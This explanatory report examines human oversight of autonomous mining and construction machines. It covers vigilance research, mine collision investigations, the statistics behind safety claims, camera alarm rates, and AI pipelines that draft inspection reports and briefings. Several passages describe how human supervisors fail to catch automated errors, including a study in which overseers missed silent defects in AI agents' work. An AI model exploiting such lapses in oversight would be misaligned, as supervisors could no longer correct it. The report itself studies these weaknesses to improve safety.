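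In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each operator supervised four highly autonomous military drones, rerouting them when something unexpected happened and approving certain actions. The predicted number of drones one operator could manage fell by up to 67% when the prediction included the time drones spent waiting for the operator. Operators' loss of situational awareness caused more of this waiting than queues did. The number still fell by 36% under management by exception, in which the operator can only veto. The four-truck supervisor is in a similar position, although the percentages come from a drone mission and may not apply to a haul road.

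Researchers disagree about whether fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, is too high or too low. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished how long a robot can manage alone from how long its user believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number of robots a person could handle, and their own model predicts that the gap widens as the user's belief becomes less accurate. By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the maximum team is always at least as large as fan-out. That result comes from mathematics and simulations of robots surveying an area, in which the order of the person's tasks makes a large difference. Good scheduling can get more work out of a team of robots, but it does not help a supervisor who has misjudged when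 a truck needs attention.

Contractors have already planned for each operator to supervise many machines. *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, describes a small number of operators running 20 to 30 automated machines from a control room at Naruse Dam in Japan. The machines recognise people and obstacles, stop, and restart by themselves. With so many machines to supervise, the operators could not be the main protection for someone who walks in front of one, and the contractors' design does not appear to rely on them for that.

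### Attention when nothing happens

Fewer alerts would free the supervisor, but would also make it harder to keep watching the screen attentively. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies published by Mackworth in 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A shift in a site cabin lasts many times longer. She concludes that automatic alarms have to monitor for rare faults, but asks who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working. She adds that making the operator keep a log is a poor solution, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

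In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that people perform poorly when they have too little to do because their capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload. If this is right, a supervisor who is busy 40% of the time does not hold the other 60% in reserve for an emergency. The proposal is a theory drawn from earlier research, and it would be hard to test in a site cabin.

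*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment outside construction, shows how quickly people checking automated work can become less careful. Participants oversaw AI agents that carried out computer tasks, some of which contained silent defects. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds did not correct their confidence.

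The numbers are small, and the paper describes the pattern as suggestive. Even so, contractors may be wrong to expect a near miss to keep supervisors alert for weeks.

Designers also choose how visible a system's faults are. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. The supplier's update in the invented accident made a problem harder to notice, because a truck that slows a little for a possible obstacle looks as if it is driving normally, while one that stops is conspicuous from across the site.

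### Agreeing with the machine

A supervisor watching the right screen may still accept the software's conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on this. Complacency, in which people check an automated task too little, appears when other tasks compete for their attention, for example when one truck stops and three others keep moving. Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

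Experts are susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. A second supervisor in the cabin or a posted reminder to stay alert is therefore weak protection.

Some of the clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

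When the software's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed wrong advice, even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. It also says that nobody has run a comparable experiment on live ultrasound scanning, so its own advice to sonographers is an extrapolation. Applying these results to a truck supervisor is a bigger extrapolation, because the supervisor mostly receives no message from the software, rather than a written suggestion.

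Evidence from construction is thinner. In the summer of 2025, Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues surveyed 33 American construction professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, for *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0*. In the paper's table, 65% said they would verify a digital safety plan that conflicted with human judgement, and 35% said they would accept the system's output. The text puts acceptance without review at only 3%, which the table does not support.

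In a survey, people who scored higher on accountability were more likely to say they would verify the safety plan. The correlation was modest (0.36) and could easily be chance, since it was the only one of twelve to reach statistical significance. Respondents were also answering at a desk, and might act differently on a site with trucks moving.

### Taking over after a long wait

Stopping a machine takes one press of a button, but making it safe can require a driver's skill, for example to move a loaded bucket away from a trench by remote control. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how hard to push and when. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may therefore perform like an inexperienced one, who overcorrects, waits to see what happened, and cannot easily tell a fault in the machine from his own mistake.

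The supervisor also lacks a feel for the current state of the work. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act on minimal information, when something has probably gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

She also worried about the next generation of supervisors. Many supervisors of her day had once run their plants by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would never acquire. The same could happen in construction within a few years. A supervisor whose only training is a short course like Built Robotics' could stop an excavator but might be unable to operate it by hand to get it out of danger.

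*Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of 216 studies of AI and work, lists skill loss through dependence on AI among its 14 categories of hazard. This shows how widely researchers share the concern, but the review does not measure how quickly excavator drivers lose their skills. Bainbridge, and Young and Stanton, also reason from earlier studies and did not time anyone taking over an excavator after an uneventful hour. The delay in taking over is likely to be real, but a contractor who needs a figure would have to measure it with its own supervisors and controls.

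### From the laboratory to the site

Laboratory tasks probably overstate how attentive people would be on a site, because errors are so frequent in the laboratory. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 images, whereas a site supervisor who meets one real emergency per 1,000 hours of work goes about six months between emergencies. The bricklaying tasks were also short, lasting seven minutes each, while Bainbridge expected attention to fail after half an hour.

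In other respects, people may perform better on a real site. A supervisor knows the crew, can hear someone shout, and has far more reason to care than a student in a headset. Chang et al. acknowledge that an experienced worker might react differently from the students.

Researchers have tried to make laboratory experiments more like work on a construction site. Purdue University's *Human-Robot Teaming* describes a roofing experiment in which participants wore harnesses and nailed real shingles to a sloping platform at a heat index of 107°F (about 42°C). In a bricklaying experiment, the team programmed a virtual drone to fly into the participant's body to see how a malfunction affected trust. Woei-Chyi Chang, who led the work, says that pressure to produce can make workers trust technology too much or give it too little attention.

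In virtual-reality experiments, no one loses money if work stops or gets hurt if it continues. Such experiments can show which mistakes people tend to make and which displays reduce them, but not how likely a particular supervisor is to miss a particular truck.

### What people catch, and designs that help them

People are good at noticing that a plan no longer makes sense. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users could see where a robot was going, so they often noticed it heading into a dead end and stepped in before the robot, which was measuring its progress, had detected any problem. Similarly, a site supervisor who sees a crane arrive can ask where the fence went, but the trucks' software cannot do so with an outdated map. Such errors develop slowly, so a reaction time of 5.5 seconds hardly matters.

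*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that safety specialists tend to treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge made a similar point about written procedures, which cannot cover every event and leave operators to fill the gaps. Sogand Hasanzadeh, who heads the Purdue research, says that construction still needs human input to solve problems when conditions keep changing. These arguments come from experience and are most convincing for the slow, untidy problems that fill a site manager's day.

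But more checking is not always better. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. A supervisor who tried to verify every obstacle the trucks classified would have the same problem. The supervisor's time would be better spent checking the map after every change to the fence.

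Alerts help people notice machines, but they can also slow work. The assistant in the bricklaying experiment nearly halved the time students took to look at a drone, but their bricklaying productivity fell by 28%. Chang et al. suspect that the drones themselves distracted students who knew they were coming. Some students heard the announcement and chose not to look, most often when the drone was only inspecting and needed nothing from them. Work crews may ignore alerts about a passing truck for the same reason, and so fail to notice when it leaves its route.

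Repetition weakens alerts further. Texas A&M University's *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026) describes how road workers who are around alarms and moving equipment all day can stop noticing them. An alert that asks for a specific action, such as "person ahead of truck 3, stop?", is probably harder to ignore than another beep.

Explaining the software's reasoning can increase people's trust in it, but that trust is useful only when the software deserves it. *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* reports an experiment with a tool that assesses the safety of scaffolding designs. People trusted the tool significantly more and rated it higher when it explained its logic, while the level of automation made no significant difference. The ratings measured how well people thought the tool performed. For a truck supervisor,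 the most valuable explanation may be a plain notice that the software's identification of an object is uncertain.

Better controls can leave people with more attention to spare. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared two ways of placing objects with a remote arm while monitoring something else. The 16 participants rated their workload at 18.3 on a standard scale when they used gaze-assisted supervisory control and 32.5 when they steered with a joystick. With gaze assistance, they also finished sooner, and the monitoring slowed them down less. An excavator supervisor rescuing one machine while watching three others would benefit from similar controls, though soil and buried pipes are less predictable than a laboratory target.

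To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggests that they take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She advises against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Staged faults therefore belong on a simulator or in an empty yard. Since no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, she recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. One such strategy for the four-truck supervisor would be to stop any truck that slows for no obvious reason, wherever stopping is safe, and then find out why it slowed.

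## What the safety records of autonomous mines and sites show

Driverless haul trucks have worked in surface mines for more than ten years, long enough for mining companies and regulators to record what happens when people share roads with them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a University of Queensland white paper (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), reports that there were 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, including 706 in Australia. It concludes that the risk of collision is markedly lower than with human drivers. Its main example is BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, where the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which driverless trucks took over.

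### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

The figure comes from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, a study of the mine's incident database for the financial years 2014 to 2018. They found 998 incidents involving haul trucks, 566 with manual trucks and 432 with driverless ones. The site's incident rate fell 91%, from 589 per million driving hours in the first year to 51 in the last. But the rate rose to 858 in the second year and was still 540 in the fourth, so almost all of the improvement came in the final year.

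Those rates cover the whole site, with both kinds of truck together. Comparing the trucks directly shows a much smaller difference. Manual trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 11% fewer. The incident counts and rates imply roughly 585,000 manual hours and 499,000 driverless hours. With that many hours, a gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if both kinds of truck were equally prone to incidents.

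The study's average for the whole period, 921 incidents per million hours, is also higher than its rate for any single year. That is impossible if both calculations use the same incidents and hours, which casts doubt on the frequently repeated 91% fall.

During those years, the mine also expanded, total truck hours rose, and staff learned where the driverless trucks needed lower speed limits. There was no comparison mine that kept its drivers. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had filed many incidents involving driverless trucks under "financial" impact instead of "safety", perhaps because nobody was in the cab. A search for safety incidents alone would have missed them and made the driverless trucks look safer than they were.

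The injury figures are the clearest evidence in favour of automation. Drivers of the manual trucks suffered 136 injuries, or about 233 per million hours, while technicians attending to the driverless trucks suffered three, or about six per million hours. Most of the difference arose because drivers hurt their backs, shoulders and necks when excavators dropped heavy loads into the truck or when the road was rough. Removing the driver eliminates that danger, which is a real benefit, but the lower injury rate is weak evidence about the risk to a surveyor on foot.

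According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, BHP has said that safety at Jimblebar continued to improve after the study, and Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its manual ones. Both claims are based on the companies' own figures.

### A truck, a water cart and an unmarked junction

On a night shift in August 2014, a mine controller, who directs and supervises the trucks from a control room, sent an autonomous truck to an excavator. The truck had permission to turn right at a junction and loop round to stop under the bucket. The driver of a water cart coming the other way had a screen for following the truck's path, but did not know the truck was about to turn across the road.

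The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, too fast to stop in time. It would have needed about 36 m to stop at the braking rate assumed for the trucks in the earlier stopping-distance example. The collision slightly injured the water cart driver and badly damaged the truck.

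WorkSafe WA blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The lesson for a mine is to mark a junction and tell drivers about it before releasing it to the trucks. Pascoe and colleagues add that trucks in the state could later predict where other vehicles were heading and so slow down earlier.

The trade magazine PACE Today places this collision at Jimblebar. It happened within the period of the incident study, but the study's injury count for driverless trucks leaves out the water cart driver, the person a truck actually hit. All three injuries it counts happened to technicians. The study sorted incidents by type and probably recorded this one as damage to a truck.

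### Two trucks that drove off

In December 2019, a trailer that relayed wireless signals failed at another open pit in Western Australia, and two autonomous trucks stopped. The mine sent two workers to drive them away by hand. Everyone believed the trucks had lost communication and could not move until someone restored it.

The trucks did in fact still have a connection. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, explains that they had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs. The control system had projected a "safety bubble" around those vehicles that held the trucks in place. When staff deactivated the last of the vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous orders. Each truck sounded its horn twice and moved forward. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other jumped clear.

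The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold that ended by itself, rather than the "suspended" mode that would have made them safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the workers did not notice them. The trucks also failed to detect a person about to climb aboard. A stopped truck may be in a minimum risk condition for other traffic and still endanger a repair worker on its ladder.

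DMIRS required mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told them to train and assess the people who board trucks, to assess the risk before allowing anyone to override a safety control, and to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control.

### A dozer reverses into an excavator

The most detailed of the three investigations concerns a bulldozer rather than a haul truck and is closer to construction work. At Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, semi-autonomous dozers pushed soil and rock along parallel lanes called slots while a manned excavator cleared material behind them. On 27 May 2019, a trainee was supervising three dozers from a control trailer while an experienced colleague gave instruction.

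After the midday break, the excavator driver discussed the afternoon's work with the two people in the trailer, but they did not review each dozer's position. The driver afterwards believed that all three dozers had moved to the southern end. One was still working further north in slot 16, where it had permission to push forward and reverse without anyone approving each pass. A ridge of soil separated the excavator from the slots but stopped short of slot 16. The driver was facing the rock wall when the excavator moved past the end of the ridge and the dozer reversed into the excavator.

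The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports that, at that moment, the trainee had switched from watching a second dozer to looking for the fault in a third, which had stopped. Nobody was watching the dozer in slot 16. It pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways and struck it several more times as it kept driving towards its programmed position. The excavator driver called for help on the radio, found the channel busy and changed to another. By the time the trainee heard, the dozer had stopped by itself because its tracks were slipping. About 14 seconds had passed since the first contact. The driver was unhurt.

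Several protections had failed before the dozer moved. The digital boundary around the work area stopped dozers from leaving but did not protect a manned machine already inside. A broken sensor had disabled the excavator's location system, so its position did not reach the dozers or the trainee. Nobody had reset the cameras that gave an overview of the area. The mine had also gone from one such dozer in 2015 to four in 2018 without assessing whether the extra machines needed extra controls. It had identified collision avoidance for manned machines as an option in its risk assessment, but had decided that this was not reasonably practicable.

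After the collision, the mine equipped the excavator to automatically stop any dozer that comes within 20 m. It also required everyone entering the area to carry a device that stops all the dozers within 400 m, and introduced a gap of at least two slots between manned machines and working dozers.

The mine then stopped relying on soil ridges, because the electronic system had become the main protection. That choice is questionable, because a broken sensor had disabled the excavator's electronics on the day of the collision, and soil ridges don't depend on sensors. The mine did add a check of the new systems to the control room's start-up list.

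### Failures that recur

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also sorted 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks that the Western Australian regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021. The summaries don't include operating hours, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate, but the same few problems recur.

The most common incident was a manned vehicle entering the path of an autonomous truck. This happened 18 times and led to seven collisions. The in-cab screens meant to prevent it sometimes contributed. One driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats when the vehicle crossed a truck's lane. Another was zooming out to find a truck on the map and then saw its headlights turning towards him. In another case, a driver went through a junction less than 10 m in front of a truck that had braked, and never reported it. The white paper suggests that this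 driver trusted the truck to stop.

That trust is risky because the trucks do not always grip the road. Ten of the summaries describe a loss of traction, usually on a wet surface. Pascoe and colleagues explain that driverless trucks cannot detect that a road is wet, so people have to notice the rain and set a lower speed limit. Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* reported that at Jimblebar in March 2019, an empty autonomous truck slid into the path of a loaded one during what BHP called "a fast-moving weather system". Nobody was in either truck, but the same slide could have killed a driver if the second vehicle had been a pickup.

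Restarting autonomous machines after a loss of communication is dangerous because people tend to assume a stopped machine is safe. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator driver lowered the bucket and left the cab during an outage. The connection returned while the driver was walking back, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator, according to Mining Monthly. State inspectors told mine managers to review their restart procedures.

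The water cart collision is one of several incidents in which the digital map did not match the ground. In 2018 somebody entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill rig, which then crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 m from a manned drill. Neither the drill nor the controller could detect the error. The moved fence in the invented accident is the same kind of mismatch.

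Controllers have little spare attention for catching such errors. One told Pascoe that a single controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with help from a colleague who updated the digital roads. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a researcher who saw controllers go up to six hours without a break, sometimes because nobody could replace them. Some controllers had expected automation to make the job easier but found it harder. Laboratory studies of attention support the same conclusion, but these accounts describe people working ordinary shifts.

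Mines test each software update at length before installing it, partly because manufacturers give them limited information about what has changed. A building contractor with a few hired trucks is unlikely to have the staff to do this testing.

Regulators have turned these lessons into inspection priorities. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five critical controls against collisions of autonomous equipment: the layout of roads and working areas, separation of people from machines, proximity detection, autonomous systems that are fit for purpose, and reliable isolation of a machine's energy. Energy isolation would have protected the two workers on the truck ladders. The fact sheet has no incident figures, so it does not show whether the improvement at Jimblebar has continued or spread.

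### Luck Stone's trucks and Crewline's roller

Construction has much shorter records, and the companies involved supply them. Caterpillar automated the trucks at a Virginia quarry owned by Luck Stone, a crushed stone producer. A little over a year after the fully driverless fleet started, Caterpillar said the 100-ton trucks had "safely hauled" more than 2 million tons, according to Waldschmidt (2026), in *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES (Video)*. The claim comes without figures for operating hours or near misses, and without a definition of "safely".

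Crewline, a four-person American start-up, fitted its system to a drum roller that compacted soil for 30 days on an airport extension in Austin, Texas. According to Fast Company, the contractor, Dynamic Site Solutions, reported no accidents and said daily downtime fell from six hours to under one. If the roller worked ten hours a day, the trial lasted 300 hours. A manual haul truck with Jimblebar's incident rate would have about a 75% chance of working that long without an incident of any kind. A haul truck is a different machine, but the comparison shows that a month without accidents proves little. The roller's speed of about 3 mph (5 km/h) is a better reason for confidence, because a machine that slow can stop almost at once.

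The accounts from Luck Stone, Crewline and Built Robotics mention no injuries caused by autonomous construction machines, so they include no official investigation to compare with those from the mines.

Manufacturers make larger claims for mining. Caterpillar says that its autonomous mining fleet has travelled more than 385 million km without a reported injury, and Komatsu's *AHS and Safety* claims "zero injuries related to autonomous haul trucks" since 2008. The water cart driver's injury disproves Komatsu's claim if it covers all makes of truck. If it covers only Komatsu's own, the collision may or may not contradict it, because the regulator's report does not name the truck's manufacturer. Both manufacturers' claims also depend on who is counted as injured by a truck and on whether mines report injuries to the manufacturer.

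### How many hours a clean record needs

Suppose serious injuries happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). For a clean record to rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%, which requires *rT* to be at least 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). Hence:

Highest rate still plausible = 3 ÷ hours without a serious injury

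To show that the rate of serious injuries is below one per million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 100 machines, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to log those hours. One serious injury in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

| Record with no serious injury | Hours | Highest rate still plausible, per million hours |
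|---|---|---|
| Crewline's roller, assuming 10 hours a day | 300 | 10,000 |
| Luck Stone's trucks, assuming half an hour per 100-ton load | 10,000 | 300 |
| Built Robotics' excavators | 25,000 | 120 |
| 100 machines for one year | 200,000 | 15 |
| 100 machines for 15 years | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The last column does not estimate how dangerous the machines are. Crewline's roller may be very safe, but 300 hours is too short a record to distinguish a very safe roller from a rather dangerous one. One serious injury per million hours is also not a demanding target, since a fleet of 100 machines at that rate would seriously injure someone every five years on average.

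Caterpillar's mining record covers 385 million km, or about 19 million hours at an assumed average of 20 km/h, which is a large enough sample. The doubts are about what the company counts and whether the result applies elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that the machines and their surroundings stay the same, but a software update can change the rate immediately. In the invented accident, the trucks stopped for uncertain objects before the update and kept moving after it, so the clean hours from before were poor evidence about the updated trucks. A company that updates its software every month may never collect 3 million hours on one version.

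Contractors can learn faster from events that happen more often, such as emergency stops, people entering the work zone and machines leaving their lanes. Jimblebar's driverless trucks produced 432 incidents in about half a million hours, enough to show that wet roads were the leading hazard. But 135 of those incidents were detections of a possible collision, and a truck that brakes for a vehicle in good time is working as intended. Such counts are useful only if staff record them consistently and note whether a safeguard or luck prevented harm.

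### Why mines are easier than building sites

Caterpillar's technology chief, Jaime Mineart, recalls that people used to consider job sites "too variable, too chaotic, too hard to map and predict" for autonomy. Fast Company describes a construction zone as a tightly controlled sandbox, which may be fair for an airport extension with one roller inside a geofence but does not fit a city site with several subcontractors and deliveries all day.

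Mines control who enters. Vehicles that regularly share a road with autonomous trucks carry equipment that reports their position, and vehicles without it travel under escort. Even so, the Jimblebar mine had four incidents in which a vehicle became separated from its escort. A building site has many more outsiders coming in, and most of them carry nothing that a truck's control system could track.

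A mine's main haul roads also stay in place long enough for staff to survey them and keep the digital map up to date. This seems to have mattered at Jimblebar. Trucks there tip their loads at the crusher, which they reach by a fixed route. Manual trucks hit it 24 times, while the only driverless case was a rock that fell from a truck's tray. In the loading areas, where the lanes move with the excavator, machines clearing up spilled material were involved in 66 driverless incidents but only three manual ones. However, the driverless trucks' sensors probably recorded close approaches that a driver would never have reported. Much of a building site is more like the loading areas than the road to the crusher.

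A mine usually has one company in charge of the roads, the control room and the rules. After the Wilpinjong collision, the operator could modify the excavator and require everyone in the area to carry a stop device. A principal contractor who wanted the same changes on a construction site would have to persuade an equipment hirer to alter its excavator, a software supplier to connect it, and every subcontractor to take part, for a job that might end in six months.

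Luck Stone's quarry falls between the two. It has a single owner and trucks that repeat the same trips, so a good result there would support using driverless trucks on a dam or a large earthworks project with its own closed roads. That result would be much weaker support for running them past a crew installing drains.

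## Software that watches workers, allocates work and writes safety documents

Software can affect a drainage crew's safety even if the crew never works near a driverless truck. A program may control who comes through the gate, which trench the crew enters and what the morning briefing warns about. These programs don't move machines, and someone usually reviews or acts on their output before it can lead to an injury, but that person is a safeguard only if they have the time and information to disagree with the program.

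### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Construction sites use cameras to check for missing helmets and vests, or for people too close to a machine. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier systems of this kind. Some measure the distance between workers and equipment with a single fixed camera, while others use drones to find unguarded edges. Image-recognition models often perform worse on a new site than on the one where their training images were taken. Systems that track tags on workers and machines develop blind spots when the site layout changes.

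An access gate checks a worker's card against a list of people with the right training. A scheduler proposes which crews should do which tasks, and where. Language models can draft inspection reports and safety briefings. Only the gate acts by itself, while the others produce recommendations that become decisions when the next person passes them on unchanged.

Suppose scheduling software assigns a crew to a trench at 7:00 and the foreman receives the list at 6:50. He has five crews in five places and cannot visit them all before work starts. If he hands out the list unchanged, the software has in effect decided where everyone works, even though his name is on the sheet. He does not have to explain following the list, but if he changes it, a crew may sit idle and he may have to answer for the delay. Automation bias also makes him more likely to accept the list.

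Some errors at the gate are also more likely to be noticed than others. A worker wrongly refused entry loses a day's pay and complains at once. If the gate admits someone without the right training, probably nobody notices. The contractor therefore hears mostly about refusals, and is likely to respond by making the gate more lenient.

A contractor can check whether its staff are making the decisions themselves by counting how often they change the software's output. If a foreman has issued 200 schedules without changing any, either the software produces very good schedules or he has stopped checking them. Reviewing ten of those schedules thoroughly would help the contractor tell which.

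### Ten false alarms for every real one

Camera alarms can use up a safety officer's time even when the software is accurate. Suppose a large site's cameras produce 10,000 short video segments a day, and 10 of them contain a real hazard, such as a person within reach of an excavator's swing. The software detects 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless segments.

True alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

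False alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Share of alarms that are real = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

The supplier can truthfully advertise 95% detection even though fewer than one alarm in ten is real, because harmless segments outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. At two minutes each, the day's 109 alarms would take the safety officer more than three and a half hours to check. In one hour the officer could check 30, which, if chosen at random, would include only two or three of the real hazards.

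The contractor can usually adjust how certain the software must be before it raises an alarm. The rates in the second and third rows of this table are also invented, but they show the trade-off.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share real | Hazards missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 2 |
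| 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 2% | 0.1 |

The second setting misses four times as many hazards as the first, but it may protect people better if the officer has only an hour, because 18 alarms are few enough to check. The third would be useless to anyone who had to check every alarm, although it appears safest. Whoever chooses the setting is making a safety decision and should know how many alarms the site's staff can handle.

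The software's silence can also mislead people. At the first setting, the software misses a hazard every two days, or about 125 in a working year of 250 days. But only about 1 in 20,000 silent segments contains a hazard, so people who treat silence as safety are nearly always right and easily form the habit.

That calculation covers only the hazards the software is designed to detect, in places within the cameras' view. A helmet detector raises no alarm about an unshored trench. If a parked crane blocks the view of a walkway, the software misses everyone on it until the crane moves, and a camera that has lost power raises no alarms. A screen that shows which areas have a working camera would at least help people tell whether an area has no alarms because the software found no hazard or because the area wasn't being monitored.

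### A robot that writes inspection reports

Naderi and colleagues built a system that produces a written inspection report. A four-legged robot maps its surroundings with lidar, walks between points that a person has chosen and films as it goes. Software saves one picture a second, and AI models then process the pictures in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the picture in words.
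2. A language model receives the description with relevant passages from American workplace safety regulations, and writes two rules for a safe scene and two for an unsafe one.
3. The vision-language model looks at the picture again with those four rules, rates the hazard from 1 to 5 and labels the scene safe or unsafe.
4. Another language model combines the results for the whole walk into a report with a fixed layout.

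The published instructions for step 3 contain a contradiction. The model must label ratings of 4 and 5 unsafe, but it must also label ratings of 1 to 4 safe. A rating of 4 means a serious hazard with a high risk of harm, so it should clearly count as unsafe. A rating of 3, a moderate risk that "may need attention", counts as safe. A line like this in the instructions affects every later inspection, and a site manager who reads only the report would not see it.

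The team tested the system in a laboratory with 20 planned violations across three scenes. The violations included a ladder leaning on a machine, an extension cord in water and a person standing on a lift table meant for materials. The robot walked through each scene three times and collected 442 pictures. The system correctly flagged 92.2% of the unsafe pictures in the first scene, 85.9% in the second and 78.6% in the third. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly flagged 87.2%, 81.7% and 76.2% of the same pictures. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

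The system did worse in the third scene than in the first, which is a concern for real sites. The first scene had familiar hazards and three safety signs, including one that warned of a fall hazard. The third had less familiar hazards and only one sign, a reminder to wear a high-visibility vest. Naderi and colleagues explain that written signs help such models recognise a violation. The system therefore did best where someone had already identified a danger and put up a sign.

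In the first scene it also flagged 16 of the 70 safe pictures, a false-alarm rate of 23%. That rate may be tolerable in a laboratory where half the pictures show a violation. At the same rates, the 10,000 video segments in the alarm example would produce about 9 true alarms and 2,280 false ones.

The team scored the system on pictures rather than hazards. A badly placed ladder appears in several pictures as the robot walks past, so the system could miss it in one and catch it in the next. It may also flag a picture for an incomplete reason. In two pictures of a worker on a ladder, taken a second apart, it flagged a missing harness in the first, then missing protective equipment and an unsecured ladder in the second. The team measured accuracy at step 3 and did not score the final report, the part a busy manager would read.

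In one false alarm, later steps made an early mistake more convincing. In step 1, the model misidentified a large blue water container as a paint can and described it as being on a rolling stand, which was actually behind it. Step 2 produced a rule about storing liquids on rolling stands, and step 3 applied it. The report then listed a hazardous-material violation that was backed by a sensible rule, although the hazard did not exist.

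Naderi and colleagues describe the design as keeping a human in the loop, because each step leaves text that a person can inspect. However, no step requires a person to review that text or waits for their approval, so nobody is in the loop in the usual sense after the robot sets off.

A full review would also be slow. The robot's first walk through the first scene lasted less than a minute and produced 49 pictures, with 49 descriptions, 196 rules and 49 safety judgements to check. Those records are useful for investigating an entry that somebody already doubts, such as the paint can, but much less useful for finding a hazard missing from the report, because there is no entry to trace. A manager would learn more about missed hazards by checking a sample of the pictures labelled safe.

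### Safety briefings by language model

A daily safety bulletin tells workers what hazards to expect and how to deal with them. *LM-DSB* (Zhao, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that writing one by hand takes two to three hours, and cites a finding that 25% of crews never plan for safety before a task. Those crews may get no bulletin unless software writes it.

The system runs on a consumer-grade computer. The user asks for a bulletin on a topic, such as tower cranes, and a coordinating program passes the request to three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The planner uses the weather, project information and topic to draft 11 standard sections and list questions to research. The researcher receives the most relevant passages from a construction company's 37 safety documents, summarises them and cites their sources. The writer combines the draft and the summaries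 into the finished bulletin.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on three topics: cranes in extreme cold, trenching with work in confined spaces, and hazardous energy with compressed gas. Experts wrote a reference bulletin for each topic, and the team measured how closely the system's wording matched it. On ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, the system scored 0.66, compared with 0.48 for a single language model that could search the same documents. The system's bulletins were about as long as the experts', while the single model's were 39% of that length.

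None of these figures is an error rate. A bulletin that dropped the word "not" from "do not enter the trench" would score almost as high as the correct version.

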